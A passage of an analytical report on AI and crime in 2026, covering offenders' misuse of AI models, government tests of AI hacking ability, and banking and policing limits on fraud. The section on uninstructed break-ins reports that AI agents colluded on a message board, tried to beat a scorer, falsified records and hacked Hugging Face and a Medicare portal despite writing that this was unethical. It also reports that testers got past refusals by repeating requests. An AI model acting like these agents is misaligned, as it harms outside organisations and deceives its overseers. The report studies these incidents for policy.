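The affiliates were less systematic about making money from the data. They sold some of it and threatened to publish the rest. One claimed that he had posed as an honest researcher, reported flaws to two companies he was also extorting, and collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000.

The Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from buyers. He then found a method that worked on one AI company and used it to attack about 30 others in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but all his attempts to reach the model failed. He and the activist both used attack software that anyone can download. Part of the programming that was the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign is therefore available for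 free, so later offenders can start with much less work.

The activist had no financial motive, but his campaign shows what one person can do. He worked for about a month entirely on stolen access to AI models and got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, although a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company.

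### State-linked operations in 2026

GTG-20006, whose activity matches public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they couldn't. Attackers normally have to spend time rewriting malware once it is detected. Other automated jobs renewed stolen logins and copied victims' files without human involvement. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government and its military drones.

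The group tampered with guest Wi-Fi at companies serving hotels to infect the devices of people it was interested in. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. This gives the case some outside support, though it does not confirm Anthropic's account of how much of the work AI did.

The Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates in Hunan province. It targeted about 50 organisations and kept AI agents searching for flaws in security products and network equipment. One automated process identified more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. The agents scouted foreign governments, but the operators did their hands-on work only against victims in China.

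The offenders in all these cases used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched equipment. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in its September report, a person directed every step. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the cyber attacks as cheaper rather than new, which fits the view that AI speeds up existing crime. But if one person can now do what once took a team, AI could also change who commits these crimes.

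### Why the published cases are a poor sample

An AI company can detect misuse of only its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so the share of the work that AI did autonomously in them can't be used to estimate the share in an average break-in. Klein's team also has an interest in showing that it catches serious offenders.

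The bias can also go in the other direction. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the best attackers do, because they may avoid its monitoring by using other companies' models or ones they can run themselves. Similarly, the Cisco researcher Tiffany Saade thought it odd that GTG-1002, a Chinese state group, would use an American model when it could have built something privately. She suggested that the group wanted people to notice.

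An offender who uses a stolen access key is harder to detect because the activity appears to come from the key's owner, who also pays for the computing power. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

The published cases also lag behind the technology. The offenders in the September report's cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its more capable Mythos or Fable models. Researchers have to test the strongest models to find out what they can do in a break-in.

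### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish an attack on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, because it got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems.

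A newer version of Claude Mythos finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished the second network, so it probably was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has also finished the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

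Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a 32-step attack. If every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attack, a model that completes 30 per cent of its attacks has a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, because 0.963 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 0.3. To complete 60 per cent, it needs a 98.4 per cent chance at each step. Halving the failure rate at each step therefore roughly doubles the number of completed attacks. This calculation simplifies real attacks, in which some steps are much harder than others and an agent can often retry.

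AISI also estimates how fast the hacking tasks that models can do are getting longer. Like METR, it measures a task's length by the time a person would need, but it requires an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate, and almost six times as long at the second.

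Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of faster growth. Both models were near the top of AISI's existing tests, which makes further progress hard to measure.

### What the simulated network leaves out

The test begins after the attacker has got into the network, so it leaves out most of the first stage of a real crime, and it also leaves out extortion. More importantly, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself.

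A rough calculation shows how much alert security staff could lower a model's chance of completing an attack. Suppose a model would complete 60 per cent of its attacks on an undefended network, but on a defended one there is some chance at each of the 32 steps that security staff notice it and shut it out.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
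| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

Even with a 5 per cent success rate, an agent that attacked 30 similar companies would expect to take over one or two of them. This would suit a criminal who does not care which company pays, provided the failed attempts do not lead the police to him. A spy who needs one particular network gains much less from attacking many.

Later tests suggest that AI models have improved faster at finding flaws than at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent for evasion, compared with 51 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) classes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. This level describes what the model can do with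 the right tools and access, and does not mean that criminals have used it in this way.

If AI were already helping offenders find flaws, more break-ins should start with a flaw and fewer with a stolen password. Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon that fit this prediction. Offenders got in through a flaw in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as a way in. But a few serious flaws in widely used products could have the same effect without AI.

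### When offenders can run such agents unwatched

Some forum members had already turned to open-weight models, which they download and run themselves. The developer of such a model cannot read the conversations, close an offender's account or withdraw the model. If these models lag far behind the best commercial ones, defenders have time to prepare for attacks that only closely monitored models can carry out today.

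AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier commercial models and found them 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a commercial model from February 2026 on short tasks that test separate skills, and one from November 2025 in the simulated networks. AISI considers the simulated-network comparison weaker because it used fewer tests.

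Guardrails did little to obstruct these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by repeating the request a few times. An offender can also train a downloaded model not to refuse. Low-skilled forum members may still lack the hardware and expertise for this, but a successful extortion gang could pay for both.

Cost is unlikely to stop such a gang either. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek failed by chance, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek did worse than GLM-5.2.

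Once offenders' tools stop depending on an AI developer's servers, the developer can no longer monitor them or shut them off. The Next Web reports that a consultant used Claude to build a platform in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. An extortion gang could also develop its software with a commercial model, then carry out its attacks with a local one that nobody else can monitor.

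If a lag of 4 to 7 months held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April result between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it significantly less capable than the newest commercial models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive work without refusing. Once an open-weight model can finish the 32-step attack, cases from AI companies will become a much less reliable guide to what offenders are doing, because offenders will be using models that those companies do not run.

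## Break-ins by AI agents that no one had ordered

The spies and criminals in Anthropic's reports had decided to attack somebody before giving an AI agent any task. In 2026, agents also broke into the systems of several companies and a government without anyone having decided on an attack. These break-ins are the closest known cases to an uninstructed offence. They happened while AI companies or outside testers were training or testing models, so people disagree about how much they show about crime.

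### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. It described the tests as misconfigured. One of the models, Mythos 5, also uploaded a malicious software package to a public code library, and it ran on 15 systems.

The Ukrainian news site bzh.life briefly reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's tests had started a month earlier. Gemini was being tested by Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. A Meta model also behaved in unsanctioned ways during Irregular's tests.

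A misconfigured test can be a fairly innocent explanation for a break-in. If a tester tells an agent to attack an imaginary company but forgets to cut off the internet, the agent may attack a real company with a similar name as though it were part of the exercise. A human who attacked the real company by the same mistake would have a good defence in English law, because he would not know that his access was unauthorised. The explanation is much weaker if the agent carries on despite clear signs that the target is real.

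### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case began as a research task, not a hacking test. In June an OpenAI agent was supposed to find published figures on how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. One place it looked was a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent exploited a flaw and read files that were not public.

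The damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or passwords. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

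Marles also said that the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared entirely normal, but later disclosures cast doubt on this. Before it turned to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved survey statistics and configuration details. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

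Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, presented to the Australian parliament in November, show how slowly news of the breach spread. The table uses the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and adds the public announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date |
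| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the incident |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in 84 days after it happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered it otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised for the delay and said the company had wanted to understand the facts first.

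### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of test software through a specified flaw and retrieve data called a flag as proof. Agents were instructed to use only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be unable to communicate with each other.

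The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

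Between 30 and 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because nobody can break into the test software through the flaw that the task specifies. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a shared system and set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents used.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI had not set up this check, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it by tampering with the test software, their own records or the scoring.

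This work led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July they got into the company's servers and started moving through its internal systems. About 700 agents joined in before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By then they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They had also been running programs on a computer that another firm rented from the cloud company Modal.

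Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI's technical report says that agents were already using the shared system to communicate in May, and that they compromised it in early July and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

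### How often agents do this

AISI checked 122 runs of its own security tests and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about one run in 12. An unsanctioned action is not necessarily an offence. Wijk and colleagues, citing AISI's incident report, note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

OpenAI's review suggests a far lower rate across all kinds of work. The company searched billions of training and test runs, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Assuming two billion runs and one incident per organisation, that is about one incident in every 20 million runs.

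Neither figure can be applied directly to agents in ordinary use. AISI's runs were hacking tests, where an agent has both the tools and a reason to attack something. Many of OpenAI's runs probably had no connection to the internet, and its review was not finished. But even at a rate of one in 20 million, a service whose agents carried out 100 million tasks a day would have five incidents a day.

### What the agents were after

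None of these agents is known to have tried to make money. The Medicare agent needed a statistic, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues, who saw the agents' reasoning a few weeks later, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer.

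Personal gain also fits the evidence poorly. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A few recruited others, pressuring agents to volunteer if they had little budget left. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain this behavior. Nobody has yet tested that explanation.

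The agents did take things of value, including login details and the use of other people's computers, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. But they used them for their assigned tasks, and there is no sign that they sold any or saved them for later. The plumber's agent that forges an invoice goes further, because its owner has told it to pursue money. No published case from 2026 involves a task with that goal.

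### Whether they recognised that it was wrong

Fortune's article also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The article suggested that the models did not know they were hacking, but the transcripts contradict this. Agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, then joined in because they expected the results to be useful to the group. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to take no part.

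Some agents also hid what they did. In small tests of the method, at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that an agent had falsified. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer, not people. However, one agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless and could have fooled a human reviewer as easily as a machine.

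This evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say that, except where they mention it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search it. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This bias would probably have made the agents look better than they were, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

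### Accidents of testing or a readiness to offend

Several facts support the view that these cases were testing accidents. OpenAI says its models were "operating under reduced safeguards" during the ExploitGym tests. It had switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The tests rewarded break-ins, and a large share of the tasks had no honest solution. None of these conditions are present when a customer asks a public chatbot to plan a holiday. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the agents' behaviour there was also accidental.

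The view that these break-ins were accidents fits some cases better than others. It fits the hacking test that was wrongly connected to the internet. In the Hugging Face case, it explains why the agents started to cheat, but it explains less well why they went on to attack an outside company that they knew was off limits. It fits the Medicare case least well, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything and its task was the kind of research that people give to AI agents every day. However, the agent lacked the safeguards of a public model, which might have stopped when the portal refused.

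Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, takes the other side in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. The two views are compatible, because the third view of future crime predicts that agents will break into companies for this reason, and the company suffers the same intrusion either way.

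More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began took part in it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the total, but most of the others probably never found the board. The 90 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to how these models responded to an opportunity, though most of the agents that had reached the board were already there to cheat.

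The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Researchers could find out more by giving agents ordinary business tasks inside a sealed copy of the internet, with fake banks and fake customers. Half of the agents would get tasks they could complete honestly, and the other half would get tasks they could complete only by fraud. If agents cheated only when they had no honest way to succeed, developers could prevent much of the harm by telling them to give up and report failure. If they also cheated when an honest method was merely slower, the problem would be much more serious. The agents tested should have the same safeguards as public models, because customers will use those models.

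### Why nobody may be guilty

Computer misuse laws punish people for what they knew or intended. An agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. OpenAI's staff did not know about the Medicare break-in when it happened and did not want it.

Morris's conviction for releasing his worm stood because he had intended the access, though not the damage. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Under the reasoning in Morris, a lack of malice would be no defence for a person who had intended the access, so OpenAI's stronger defence is that no person intended it.

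If a human employee had written that an attack was unethical and outside his job, and then joined it, prosecutors would have excellent evidence of a guilty mind. An agent's written reasoning can provide the same evidence, but prosecutors have nobody to charge.

Carelessness is easier to show, because agents at OpenAI had been misbehaving since May. But an offence that requires knowledge or intent does not cover a company that merely ran a risk. Victims could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent, although Services Australia would struggle to show much loss.

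The law can more easily hold people responsible when an agent's offence brings in money. If the plumber learns that his agent forged an invoice and decides to keep the $80,000, he has made a dishonest choice of his own and might be guilty of an offence for it. An owner faces no such choice when his agent only reads some files.

### How the authorities have responded

Australia has gone furthest. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident, though his government did not publish the review's findings. It plans to create a regulator that can test AI models and impose significant penalties, and to introduce legislation in 2027.

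Some reports made the recommendations sound firmer than they were. Reuters wrote in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that Australia would require companies to report breaches. The recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But Albanese presented mandatory reporting as part of the plan, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome it.

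The review also asked for options for a new offence of failing to prevent AI misconduct. British bribery law has had a similar offence since 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if its directors knew nothing, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Such an offence would fit OpenAI's position better than a computer misuse charge. But the British offence still requires a person to commit bribery, and an AI agent cannot commit an offence. An Australian version would have to define the misconduct by what the agent did, whether or not it had a guilty mind. Parliament would then have to decide which precautions are adequate for a technology whose behaviour surprised its makers.

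It is still unclear whether the Medicare break-in was illegal under existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's rewrite of other outlets' reports, says that the agent broke no current law. It also gives a different reason for the lack of charges. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In October the government was still considering the legal question.

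In the United States, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can bring civil cases but cannot prosecute crimes.

The companies have started to look harder for such incidents. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company now monitors models in real time during training, and it warned the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites.

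More searching will turn up more cases, so the number of known incidents may rise even if agents behave better. Official crime figures, by contrast, can miss incidents. The Medicare break-in became known because the company responsible disclosed it, and the police had no crime report to count.

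## What limits the growth: payment controls, policing, patching and competition for victims

Offenders who want money must get payments past banks, which block or recover much of what criminals try to take. Police raids, software patches and competition among offenders also limit crime. As far as anyone knows, none of the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 tried to make money, so none had to get past payment controls. AI seems to help offenders most where a control depends on the victim's judgement, and less with things they must get from other people, such as bank accounts and loyal customers.

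### How banks stop or recover a payment

Suppose a building firm that owes a timber merchant $80,000 receives forged payment details. Before sending the money, the firm's bank can check whether the merchant's name matches the name on the receiving account. It can also display a warning, or hold the payment while an employee phones the firm. The receiving bank may notice that an account with a history of small deposits has received $80,000. If the firm discovers the fraud after paying, the two banks can try to freeze whatever is left and trace the rest to the next account.

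Freezing can work well when the victim reports quickly. Since 2018 the FBI has had a team that asks banks to stop stolen transfers. In 2025 it took on 3,900 cases involving $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, according to the FBI. But the money in those cases equalled less than 6 per cent of the year's reported losses, and the cases averaged almost $300,000 each. In a broader set of claims, British banks recovered only 16 per cent of the money and got at least some back in 28 per cent of claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the payments regulator.

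One of the FBI's cases began in March 2025, when an elderly house buyer in Missouri received a forged email telling the buyer to send more than $1.3 million to the wrong account. The bank froze the account and found that other victims had paid into it. The swindlers had tricked its owner with a different scam and told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised it and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money. The gang either had no better account for $6 million or did not know that the bank was watching this one.

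### Why better software does not supply bank accounts

Suppose a gang gains control of 20 bank accounts a month and can move $50,000 through each before the bank closes it. The gang can keep at most $1 million a month, however much an AI agent persuades victims to send. If many gangs used such agents, they would compete for accounts, and the money launderers who supply the accounts could charge more and take much of the profit from better persuasion.

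But AI can help gangs get accounts. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) of UK Finance, the banks' trade body, that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to get past the checks for opening accounts. They also report a 16 per cent rise in money mule activity in 2025. Gangs can also trick people into lending their accounts, as they did with the account owner in the Missouri case, and language models are good at that kind of deception. Banks use their own software to look for such accounts, and UK Finance says the industry disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025. Overall, AI probably weakens this limit somewhat.

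Cryptocurrency weakens payment controls. A victim who pays in cryptocurrency sends it straight to the offender's wallet, and software can create new wallets instantly with no identity check. No bank can take the payment back, so a gang can collect from thousands of victims without money mules. Most gangs still have to exchange the proceeds for ordinary money, and investigators can follow payments on the public ledger for years. Very large seizures are rare, but in October 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had taken control of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. They linked it to the head of a Cambodian business group whom they accused of running scam compounds.

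Most victims buy the cryptocurrency with money from a bank account, so banks usually get one chance to intervene, but they can stop the victim only if the victim listens.

### When the customer wants to pay

British banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a thief makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into making it. The table combines UK Finance's annual figures with its half-year figures, as given in LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

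| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change on first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | £703.4 million | £343.5 million | −2% |
| Authorised losses | £576.4 million | £316.0 million | +22% |
| Total losses | £1,279.8 million | £659.5 million | +8% |

Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to steal. They did about as well in the first half of 2026.

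In 2020 more than half of the losses from authorised fraud came from payments that swindlers redirected, as in the timber merchant's case. By 2025 these made up just under a quarter, and losses from false invoices were the lowest since 2020. Name checks probably helped. They cannot help when victims pay the person they meant to pay, for an investment, a purchase or a romance that turns out to be fake, because the victims already know and trust the name. Losses from these frauds rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million.

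AI weakens payment controls most in these frauds. An agent that has spent weeks winning someone's confidence can also prepare them for the bank's questions. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that their side of the conversation was about "breaking the spell". The FBI tries something similar by contacting people it believes are victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. It reached 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78 per cent did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, about $60,000 each, though it has to guess how much more they would have lost.

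### What happened when banks had to pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Britain is the only country with such a rule, according to Seers, writing for Reuters. These frauds used to cost receiving banks little, and the rule gives them a reason to look for money mules among their customers.

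Frontier Economics estimates that authorised fraud through Britain's main instant payment system was 21 per cent lower in the refund rule's first year than in 2023, or £73 million a year. It fell most at the banks that had previously had the most fraud, which suggests that the rule caused at least part of the fall. One bank that had not joined the earlier voluntary scheme said its chief executive reviewed its defences because of the new costs. It then built new detection software and began to hold risky payments. Refunds do not seem to have made customers careless, and only 24 per cent of them had heard of the rule.

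The rule covered every bank at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule does not cover, such as those sent abroad, where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, more than half the estimated saving. Scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges also increased.

The fall is hard to reconcile with the rise in UK Finance's totals. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the payment took place, so some of the investment scams in UK Finance's figures for 2025 began before the rule took effect. Old cases are a weaker explanation for the rise in the first half of 2026, when losses from purchase scams rose by 24 per cent and losses from advance-fee scams rose by 73 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters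 Steal £660m*. People who pay for a phone that never arrives usually notice within weeks. Frontier Economics' data ended in 2025, so the rule may have caused a one-time drop in fraud before it began to grow again.

### How soon criminal services come back

Police can seize a criminal service's web address, but the owners often have a new one within days. In an early operation against booters, which knock websites offline for a fee, American authorities seized 15 addresses. One booter had a spare address ready, and three days later that address was among the world's million most popular sites, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). The seizures brought victims no relief, probably because the machines that carried the attacks were still online.

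A larger international operation began in December 2022. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the booters seized in its first wave came back, typically within a day. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but the effect lasted only about six weeks. After a second wave, every booter returned, typically within two days, and attacks hardly fell.

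AI could not make these recoveries much faster. The owners mainly lost customers, as the sites that returned had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Police had also set up fake booters, so customers could not be sure who was running a site. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post about the same research, concludes that police should aim to keep the market from ever seeming stable. In April 2026 police seized another 53 addresses and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop, according to news reports listed by the security company Aviatrix.

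Ransomware gangs also depend on trust. Victims have little reason to pay a gang if they doubt it will keep its word, and the partners who carry out many of the break-ins need to trust that they will get their share. In February 2024 an operation led by the National Crime Agency took over the website of LockBit, then the largest gang, and used it to display information about the gang's partners. LockBit was back online within a week, but by May the agency reported that the gang's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent and that its active partners had dropped from 194 to 69. LockBit still ranked seventh among the types of ransomware that victims most often reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI identified 63 new types that year.

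Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. Its first estimate for 2025 was about $820 million, although gangs claimed many more victims that year. Takedowns, better backups and a growing refusal to pay probably all contributed to the fall. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI were just over $12 million in 2024, according to The Record (2026), but these reports are too incomplete to confirm the trend.

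Arrests have a similar weakness when a gang can replace its workers. The FBI and Indian police made about 175 arrests in 2025 in joint operations against fraudulent call centres, which specialise in fake technical support and impersonating officials. American complaints about these two frauds still rose by half, from 53,369 to 80,218, though they might have risen faster without the arrests.

AI could also weaken policing by making offenders less reliant on shared services. Booters and ransomware services are good targets for police because hundreds of offenders depend on each one. If an offender could have an AI agent build and run his own tools, he would not need to rent them, and police would have to find him separately. For now, an AI company can still close his account, unless he runs the model himself.

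### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software makers fix flaws by publishing updates, but an update protects only those who install it, as the WannaCry attack showed. Publishing an update can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Firms often delay installing an update because it might break a payroll system or a hospital scanner. In its 2025 report on data breaches, Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the serious flaws it tracked in equipment such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

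Suppose attackers need 10 days to turn an update into a working attack, and a firm installs the update on day 32, so it is exposed for 22 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 31 days, and cutting it to zero would add only one more. Installing the update within a week would make a much larger difference, reducing the exposure from 31 days to at most six.

The number of flaws that attackers can exploit matters more than how fast they exploit them. If attackers once had time to exploit 5 of every 100 flaws, and each left the firm exposed for 22 days, the total was 110 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. If AI lets them exploit 50, each for 31 days, the total is 1,550, about 14 times as many.

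Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has become much better at both finding and exploiting flaws. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly serious. Anthropic then had the model try several hundred times to turn such flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded only twice. In April the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded 181 times in a similar test.

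Defenders with good systems have kept up. Mozilla said in April that one new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. But Anthropic said that software makers had so far fixed fewer than 1 per cent of all the flaws the model had found. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

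AI therefore makes patching a stronger limit on attacks against a browser that updates itself, but a weaker one for a hospital with machines it cannot easily switch off. A growing share of break-ins start with a software flaw, which may mean that slow organisations are falling further behind on patching. Patching also does not stop intruders who log in with stolen passwords.

### Too many offenders for the same victims

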